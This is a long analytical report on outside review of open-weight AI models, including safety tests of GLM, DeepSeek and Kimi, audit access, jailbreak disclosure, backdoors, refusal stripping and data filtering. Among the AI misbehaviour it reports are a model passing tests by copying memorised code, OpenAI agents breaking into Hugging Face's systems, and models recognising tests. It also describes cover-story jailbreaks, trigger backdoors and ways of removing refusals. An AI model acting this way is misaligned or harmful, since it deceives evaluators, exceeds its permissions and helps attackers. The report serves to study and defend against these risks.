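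In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 refused plainly malicious requests but complied with 64% of them when they came with a misleading cover story, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. Anthropic has a commercial reason to publicise such results, but they resemble what CAISI, which does not sell models, had published about GLM-5.2 two months earlier.

After Z.ai's two weeks of testing, the model still helped with attacks as long as nobody mentioned a bad purpose, which was the weakness outsiders had described most clearly. Z.ai may have fixed other things in that time. It gave no immediate comment on Irregular's report, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Z.ai may have decided that the behaviour is useful to defenders and worth keeping, in which case more outside reports would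 not change it.

Irregular also found a subtler fault in a separate test, in which it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The researchers found that in roughly 80% of the successful attempts, the model had drawn on code memorized in training, so it could compare the altered code with the original. The instructions for this test did not forbid that. In another test they did, and the model still repeatedly copied out memorized code.

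A reviewer who looked only at the final answers would have scored these attempts as successes. Irregular found the problem by going through transcripts of how the model had reached them, which takes much more work than running a benchmark. Having more people run the same benchmark would not have revealed it. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so their benchmark scores can also mislead people about progress.

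### DeepSeek, Kimi and the speed of review

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on 1 May. DeepSeek's own figures made the model look about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked those on which DeepSeek did badly. CAISI (2026) again ran the weights on its own machines, so the developer never saw the secret test questions.

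Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested V4 Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and that the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

For Kimi K3, by contrast, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment on 23 July, a week after Moonshot opened hosted access and four days before it released the weights. K3 trailed the best American models but was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had no active defenders. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot released the weights on schedule.

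The table lists how long each review took, what access the reviewers had, and what the developer did afterwards.

| Model | Reviewer | Time from release to publication | Access | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | A few weeks at most | Downloaded weights | No known change |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 31 days | Downloaded weights | No known change, and GLM-5.3 had a similar weakness |
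| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI | At least seven weeks, counting to The Next Web's report | Hosted access would have been enough | Did not answer questions |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 7 days | Hosted, before the weights were public | Published the weights as planned |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | About seven weeks from the announcement, or five from the weights | Downloaded weights | No immediate comment |

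The fastest review in the table did not use public weights, and none of the others depended on looking inside the model. The reviewers gave the model questions and tasks and examined its output, which they could have done through a hosted service with the developer's cooperation. Having the weights let them work independently of the developer and test what a downloader actually gets. CAISI warns that a hosted version of the same model may give different results, particularly on safeguards. But CAISI left the trained-in refusals in place, so its results understate how easily a determined person could misuse the model.

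Public weights do not guarantee quick publication of test results either, even when the reviewer is independent of the developer. A former State Department official writing in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months while leaders of the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, could not decide what to do.

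The reviewers are also fewer and more alike than the word "crowd" suggests. Two governments, a rival developer and a few specialist organisations produced most of these findings, and nearly all of them were looking at hacking. One exception came in November 2025, when NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, measured how closely Kimi K2 Thinking's answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, a question its developer had little incentive to investigate. But a fault in how these models explain a prescription in Amharic, for example, could go unnoticed in every review in the table.

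### Behaviours that somebody has hidden

A malicious contributor planted the xz backdoor, and two demonstrations in 2026 showed that open-weight models are vulnerable to something similar. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, planted a hidden behaviour in one of Alibaba's small Qwen models. When the model was working as a coding assistant, a certain trigger made it hand over the project's credentials, the secret codes that give access to other systems. Help Net Security reports that the researchers thought "almost nothing you run today would notice". In a separate study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe found that changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters was enough to plant a lasting backdoor.

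Both teams planted the behaviour themselves, so neither result is evidence that any developer's published model contains such behaviour. The results do show that a model can pass its tests and still be unsafe.

Such a flaw is hard to find because the model behaves normally until it receives the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, and if a million reviewers each tried a million different ones, they would cover less than 1% of them. The formula for the chance that at least one reviewer finds a flaw gives a low figure when each reviewer's chance is so close to zero. Reviewers also would not notice a slowdown, as Freund did, because a model with altered weights does the same number of calculations as before.

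In their paper, Microsoft and Nvidia recommend checking where a model came from before testing what it does, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A developer can sign its files cryptographically so that users can confirm nobody has altered them since. This is a good defence against a stranger who uploads a doctored copy of GLM-5.3, but it doesn't help if the developer or one of its employees planted harmful behaviour before signing. In the software project XZ Utils, for example, the bad releases were signed by Jia Tan, one of the project's own maintainers.

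Supporters of open release can fairly reply that a closed model could hide the same behaviour, and that outsiders would have less chance of finding it. Someone who has the weights can at least compare a suspicious copy with the original to see which numbers differ, or study the model's internal activity for signs of a trigger. This is a reason to give researchers the weights, but it is weakened by the lack of a dependable way for ordinary reviewers to find such behaviour.

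Model files can also contain a hidden danger closer to ordinary malware. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run code on a user's computer when the user loads the file, and attackers have used it to conceal malicious code. Reviewers can inspect that code like any other program, and repositories scan for it, although F5 Labs cautions that a clean scan does not guarantee safety.

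### Which faults many reviewers catch

Outside reviewers of open-weight models reliably catch faults that appear in response to ordinary requests and that someone already has a test for. The best examples are missing refusals and inflated performance claims, which several organisations found within weeks of a release. Faults in how a model reaches its answers take closer study, and a few patient specialists have been better at finding them than many people running the same benchmark. Past reviews give little reason to expect reviewers to find behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden.

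Outside review of open-weight models has so far mainly produced information rather than repairs. A bank that reads CAISI's report can choose another model or put a filter in front of GLM-5.2, and a government can use the report to judge what attackers will soon be able to do. Attackers can read it too, which is why Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to act promptly. Someone planning a break-in will learn from the published reviews that GLM-5.3 refuses openly criminal requests but often complies when given a cover story.

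## Can outsiders review a model whose weights stay private?

Reviewers found most of the known faults in GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 without looking inside the models. If developers who keep their weights private can offer equally good review, the main benefit claimed for open release does not require releasing the weights. Whether they can do so depends on how deeply outsiders may examine a model and on who decides what they see.

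### Five levels of access

| Access | What a reviewer can do | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Send requests through the same filters as any customer | Can an ordinary user get harmful help today? |
| Unfiltered service | Send requests with the host's filters switched off | Would the model still refuse if the filters failed? |
| Fine-tuning access | Train a copy on the developer's servers | Does the model have dangerous abilities that it normally refuses to use? |
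| Internals under contract | Record and change the model's internal numbers, and read training data and documents, without taking a copy | What in the model or its training causes a fault? |
| Full weights | Study and alter a private copy | Does anyone else get the same result, without the developer's permission? |

Outsiders who can only send a model requests and read its answers have black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) argues that this leaves too much unexamined. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, so they can find faults but can't prove that there are none. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

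Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers, but may not ask the questions that would reveal a difference. An auditor with access to the internals can record the model's internal numbers during many such conversations and train a simple program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program fails, the model's internals probably don't encode the user's politics. That is stronger evidence than many even-handed answers, though they acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

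Levels of access between ordinary customer use and full access to the weights also matter. A customer who gets a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a filter, and someone who stole the weights would get the model without the filter. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has only hidden.

Reading the training data, code and internal test results is especially useful. A download of the weights usually includes none of them, so a well-run private review can go deeper in this respect than a public release. Outsiders who found that GLM-5.2 helped with attacks could only guess which part of its training was responsible, but a reviewer inside the company might have been able to look it up.

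*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box tests, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that these tests work on any kind of model, show how the system behaves in practice, and carry less risk than deeper access. It does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers and so gains from demand for thorough audits.

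Later evidence supports Casper and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, asking it more test questions will not help much.

### Structured access

In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane used the term "structured access" for an alternative to publishing a model. The developer keeps the weights private but lets other people use the model, with limits on who can use it and what they can do with it. The term now often refers to giving chosen outsiders deeper access than the public has.

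Casper and colleagues describe several ways to let outsiders audit a model without giving them a copy of it. A developer can run the auditor's analysis on its own servers and send back the results. It can give the auditor a mock version of the model for preparing the tests. Or it can let auditors work in a secure room on its premises, much as nuclear inspectors visit power plants. With remote access, some results would let a clever auditor reconstruct the weights, so somebody has to settle disputes over which requests are too revealing.

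Government institutes were among the first outsiders to get more access than customers have. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. According to CyberScoop, AI companies gave government researchers access to models, training data and classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers. UK AISI examined a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release in 2025.

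For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the non-profit, which evaluates frontier models, test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Those models were not yet available to paying customers, let alone for download.

Independent researchers get much less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* how hard it is to report a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that involve weapons of mass destruction, but a researcher must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even flaws the company has fixed. The company then grades the report by criteria the researcher cannot see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their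 reporting programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

### What FAR.AI found without the weights

The best recent evidence that outsiders can find faults in closed models comes from FAR.AI, the research non-profit that Gleave runs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI researchers sent several hundred thousand prompts to four closed models under identical conditions. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking.

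They found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave put the number of universal jailbreaks at "tens to hundreds" in two of the four. Even tens would be a lot for models that their developers had already tested.

FAR.AI warns that failing to find a jailbreak does not guarantee that a model is secure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood FAR.AI's tests, to help with cyberattacks. As with GLM-5.2, different reviewers found different things.

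When WIRED asked the four developers to comment on jailbreak findings, Google said it was constantly working to improve its safeguards, and Anthropic credited its sustained investment in them. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond. These replies don't show whether anyone fixed the weaker models. A case from 2025 is better documented. FAR.AI found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risks.

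Such repairs reach every user of a closed model at once. FAR.AI says that known defences exist for every weakness it found, so the developers of the weaker models seem to lack motivation more than knowledge.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic and give them access similar to an employee's. He also said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised similar access. The pledges came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July.

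Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic has since done much of what it promised. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot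 veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited access. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report, and needs approval to publish.

METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. METR listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell that something is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. If the model were published, sceptics could at least repeat some of the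 tests.

OpenAI has so far done less. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the limited terms on which four outside groups will work with OpenAI. Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own safety tests and may not publish results about models that are only in internal use. METR will study a single training run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz notes that nobody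 has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

The assessors do not yet have the employee-like access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that they cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

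### The developer's control over the reviewers

Even when a developer grants generous access, it still chooses who reviews its models. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement includes the same restriction.

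The developer can also end reviewers' access, and that possibility may make them cautious. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days investigating at OpenAI but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit. They stood by their findings, but told Reuters that the risk of discouraging developers from allowing outside investigations had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

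Employees may be nervous as well. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI fired three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

Reviewers sometimes criticize a company they depend on. In May, METR (2026) published its review of part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

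Control over publication is a harder problem. In a trial over the summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers had agreed not to reveal on their own what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but the researchers had not verified this, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

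There are also very few reviewers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Suppose each of the six has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%. For 200 casual outsiders who also work independently and each have a 2% chance, it is about 98%. If the six work as one team and run the same tests, their chance is closer to 20%.

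If a flaw is visible only in the training records, 200 outsiders with the weights can't find it, and adding more people wouldn't help. Six insiders with access to those records are well placed to look for that kind of flaw, but they are poorly suited to checking for bad medical advice in Amharic.

### Legal protection and a public body

More outsiders would test closed models if they couldn't be punished for it. Looking for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use, so an honest researcher risks losing an account or being sued. A developer could promise not to act against people who test in good faith and report what they find. Anthropic has nearly done this for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing. But Anthropic doesn't pay for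 these reports, and the programme does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

Legal protection would bring in the variety of reviewers that embedded teams lack and place little burden on developers, but it would not let anyone examine a model's internals. Criminals could claim to be researchers, so developers would need a way to check researchers' identities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an independent clearing house that would vet researchers, grade their reports by a common standard and alert every affected developer. Researchers could publish after developers had a limited time to make repairs. Software has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988.

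A public body, rather than the developer, could choose the reviewers and decide what they may see and publish. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing in the United States, where a public board sets common standards and the law limits auditors' conflicts of interest. The British and American institutes have the expertise for such a role, but they test closed models before release largely because the developers let them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a commitment by Anthropic to get an outside review of a risk report if it is heavily redacted, but this applies only to highly capable models, and Anthropic, rather than a public body with legal powers, decides whether the redactions are heavy enough to require the review.

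Governments have their own reasons to withhold results. CAISI's findings on DeepSeek R1, for example, went unpublished for months. A public body would therefore need to be required to publish its findings, except for details that would help an attacker. It would also be unlikely to examine faults that its government prefers to ignore.

### Publishing the weights after a delay

A developer could also keep a model closed while it is new and publish the weights a year or two later. Researchers could then study its internals, repeat old experiments and check what the developer and its chosen evaluators had said about it. Knowing this might make the developer and evaluators more careful from the start, because false assurances would be easier to expose. Before publishing the weights, the developer could earn money from the model, watch how people misuse it, and give defenders time to prepare.

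The main drawback of releasing weights late is that most customers may have moved to a newer model by then, so the review comes too late to protect them. The review may still help if the newer model shares a base with the old one, as GLM-5.3 does with GLM-5.2. But attackers could also use the old weights to develop attacks and then try them on the current closed model. Such attacks have carried over even between models from different developers.

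Delaying release does not make a dangerous model safe. Instructions for making a virus will be as useful to a terrorist in two years as they are today, unless vaccines or controls on materials have improved. Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. This is more sensible than a fixed date because a developer could publish a harmless model at once and hold back a dangerous one for as long as necessary.

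Closed developers would probably resist any fixed date. Anthropic does not show its models' architecture even to METR, and anyone who downloaded the weights could work out most of it.

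## Can safeguards survive release?

Most of the safeguards on a closed model would be useless against a determined person who had its weights. The host's filters and account checks do not apply to downloaded copies of a model, and anyone with a copy can train away the refusals it has learned.

Some developers also publish a separate filter for people who run the model themselves. Casper and colleagues mention filters from Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia. Such a filter is useful to a bank that wants to prevent its customer-service chatbot from giving inappropriate answers, but a fraudster will leave it switched off.

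Refusals are easy to remove because they mostly affect whether a model gives an answer and leave the knowledge behind it in place. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had specially protected. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer. After tampering, every model scored above 0.74 while keeping at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. One Mistral model had already scored 0.64 before tampering. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to compromise.

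### How many stripped models there are

WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, says Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models that people had stripped of their refusals using one method, up from about 600 in 2024. Researchers at the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a consortium that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, found that these outnumbered models stripped by other methods.

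Each listing is an altered model that someone has uploaded, so people without the skill to alter one themselves can download it. The number of listings does not show how many people use these models, or for what. Transformer reported that hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss alone appeared after its release, so the 6,000 listings probably represent far fewer original models. The count also leaves out every copy that someone altered but never uploaded.

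A model's abilities also limit how dangerous it is once its safeguards are removed. A small model that agrees to every request but gets its chemistry wrong is little help to someone planning a poisoning.

The evidence of actual use is anecdotal. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and a would-be phone scammer who asked a cybercrime forum how to get around refusals. Uncensored models also have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, worries less about the information these models provide than about their tone, because some cheerfully encourage users who propose building a bomb.

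### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make models' refusals much harder to remove. In one approach, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks achieve less. In another, known as circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that harmful requests scramble its internal processing.

The inventors of such methods often report that the protection withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other people tested the methods, the best withstood only several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. A step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but an attacker can still run several hundred steps with very little work.

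Hossain and colleagues reached a similar result. Besides the five protected models, they applied seven published defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. One defence, TAR, lowered a Llama model's worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But it also cut the model's general score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack, partly because the model stopped giving answers in the requested format. Two other defences left Llama models with general scores below 0.10, and tampering still restored most of the harmful answers.

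Some defences did better against a weakened attack. After careful tuning, one reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a firm whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but a criminal has no reason to choose the weaker attack.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learns how to make a virus more infectious, removing its refusals will not reveal that information. Developers can try to keep such knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier developers already do some basic filtering. Biology models often depend on it, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes,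 left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough test on language models, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats removed. As a safer substitute for real weapons instructions, they used a public set of questions to measure the models' knowledge of viruses and laboratory techniques that a weapon maker would also need.

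Their filter had two stages. First, a simple program flagged any document that contained at least two words from a list, such as "pathogen". This cleared more than 90% of the documents with very little computation. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then classified the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

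The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one on the threat questions, and the researchers found no loss of ability outside biology. They then trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The protection withstood this, lasting more than ten times as long as the best protections that developers add after the main training. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles did not weaken it either, though the same training quickly undid circuit breaking.

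Even so, O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not very much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think attackers would find it harder to get the text than the computing power. The project that supplied their texts and questions had spent over $200,000 on its collections, which contained only fairly harmless material. A lone extremist might never assemble a dangerous collection, but a state with its own biologists could. Nobody yet knows how much text an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

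The result also depends on how well a developer filters the training data. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish enough detail to explain such differences. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their own filtering by adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores on questions about those threats.

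### Suppression and removable modules

Two newer methods also work during the main training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

The other method stores sensitive knowledge in parts of the model that can be removed. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a small extra module for each sensitive subject. When the model trained on virology papers, the virology module always learned from them, while the main weights did only about half the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collected in the module, which the developer could later delete.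 Amodei had this method in mind when he wrote in Anthropic's July statement that there may be promising ways to make open-weight models safer.

A developer could use this to host the full model on its own servers for vetted laboratories and publish the weights without the virology module. With filtering alone, it would have to train two models, which would be extremely expensive at the frontier. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations.

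For each test of these methods, the table lists how much further training the researchers gave the model on the subject they had removed, and whether the ability came back.

| Method | Subject removed | Parameters | Further training | Result | Cost to other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Biology related to threats | 6.9 billion | 300 million tokens | Protection held | None found outside biology |
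| Filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | Medicine | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | Ability restored | Biology suffered about a third as much as medicine |
| Filtering with suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | Medicine | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | Ability restored | Little general loss, but slightly more harm to biology than with filtering alone |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language | 0.8 billion | About 0.5 million tokens per subject | Held about as well as filtering | Slight loss on ordinary text |

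The two filtering studies measured different things, which probably explains why their results seem to conflict. Glarou and Jaggi counted the ability as restored once the filtered model could predict the wording of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues asked their models factual questions. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns much medicine.

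In Glarou and Jaggi's study, an attacker needed about 20 times as much training to overcome suppression as to overcome filtering alone. The difference was only threefold for the smallest model, so it may be greater for models larger than those tested. But overcoming suppression took only 2.09 million tokens, 0.01% of what the model had originally trained on, and every protection tested failed within the study's budget.

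Removable modules were most useful when the researchers did not know which documents were sensitive. In one test, Roland and colleagues left half the training text unlabelled. After they deleted the modules, the model predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. A model trained on filtered text did about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. This advantage matters in practice because a developer sorting trillions of words will certainly miss some sensitive text. However, the model still kept a good deal of ability on the removed subjects after the modules were deleted.

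Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters. They expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the removed ability. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so.

### Why biology is easier to protect than cybersecurity

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge comes from a small and recognisable part of the training data. The methods for altering a virus are mostly in specialised papers, and most chatbot users will never need them. Removing those papers makes the model much less useful to virologists working on vaccines but hardly affects programmers and lawyers.

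Breaking into a computer, by contrast, is largely a matter of programming. Finding the Heartbleed flaw requires understanding how a program stores messages in memory and noticing that nothing checks their stated length. Writing that code properly or repairing it requires the same understanding. A developer could remove malware and hacking guides from the training data, but a good programming model could probably work out much of what was missing. If the developer removed enough programming material to prevent this, few people would want the model. Casper and colleagues list the separation of offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

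Roland and colleagues' experiment does not answer this question, although cybersecurity was one of the subjects they removed. They trained the cybersecurity module on security research papers, while the main weights still learned from ordinary code. They measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers, but did not test whether it could attack anything. They acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

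This is a serious limit for models like GLM-5.3, because outside reviewers have worried mainly about its hacking ability.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

A model can also use knowledge it never learned if someone provides it along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions about biological threats from the abstracts of research papers. Their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, which contained the answer. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

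O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. This argument is convincing when the answer is in one abstract, but less so if the model can search hundreds of papers and explain to a novice how they fit together. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model, like a person, would search less well in a subject it has no grounding in, but they know of no direct test on large models.

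The same property is useful in a closed model, because the host could give verified scientists a library of virology papers for the model to consult and withhold that library from everyone else.

### Problems that are still open

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The most basic one for a developer deciding whether to publish is that nobody knows whether any achievable resistance to tampering would be a real barrier. They estimate that even thousands of steps of further training might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Researchers have also studied further training much more than other ways of altering a model, so a defence that passes the usual tests may fail against those other methods.

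It is also unclear whether filtering will keep working as models improve. A more capable model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. The filter must also work in every language in the training data. If it performs poorly, the developer may find out only after a long training run and have to start again.

Some of the problems concern a stage between hosted access and full release. A developer could put part of a model on users' machines and keep the rest on its own servers, so that it could still cut off access. But the two parts have to exchange data for every word the model writes, which slows it down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the part kept on the servers. Encryption could in principle let people hold a model they cannot run without the developer, but current methods can handle only tens of millions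 of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

After release, it is hard even to tell where a modified model came from. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but ordinary changes such as compression or fine-tuning can erase it. It is also hard for a company to prove, without publishing its data, that it filtered the data. Cryptographers have designed proofs for this, but producing one for a large model is still too expensive.

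Developers have little commercial reason to work on any of this. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss report described testing the effects of tampering, and no report mentioned training a model to resist it. Some developers may have done more than they reported, but their users cannot tell.

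## Misuse after release: computer intrusions

In the second half of 2026, security researchers published detailed accounts of attackers who used open-weight models to break into computer networks. These accounts are stronger evidence of misuse than chat-room boasts about uncensored models, because in several cases the researchers recovered the attackers' instructions to the model and records of what it did.

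A language model only produces text, so attackers connect it to a harness, a program that gives the model tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. A model working in a harness is called an agent. Most of the harnesses in these cases were open source, and some can also work with closed models.

An intrusion can involve an open-weight model without being a result of publishing the weights. The attacker may have paid to use the model on its developer's servers, as customers do with a closed one. A closed model might have done the same work, or the attacker might have managed without AI, but against fewer targets. How much a case matters to the dispute over open release therefore depends on where the model ran, whether a closed model had refused the work or done it, and whether AI changed what the attacker could do or only how many targets one person could handle.

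### Three campaigns

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on 30 July 2026 that a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, China, had attacked more than 460 targets. The hacker sent instructions by Telegram to Hermes Agent, an open-source harness running on a DeepSeek model. Unit 42 recovered enough files to distinguish what the agent did alone from what the hacker did by hand.

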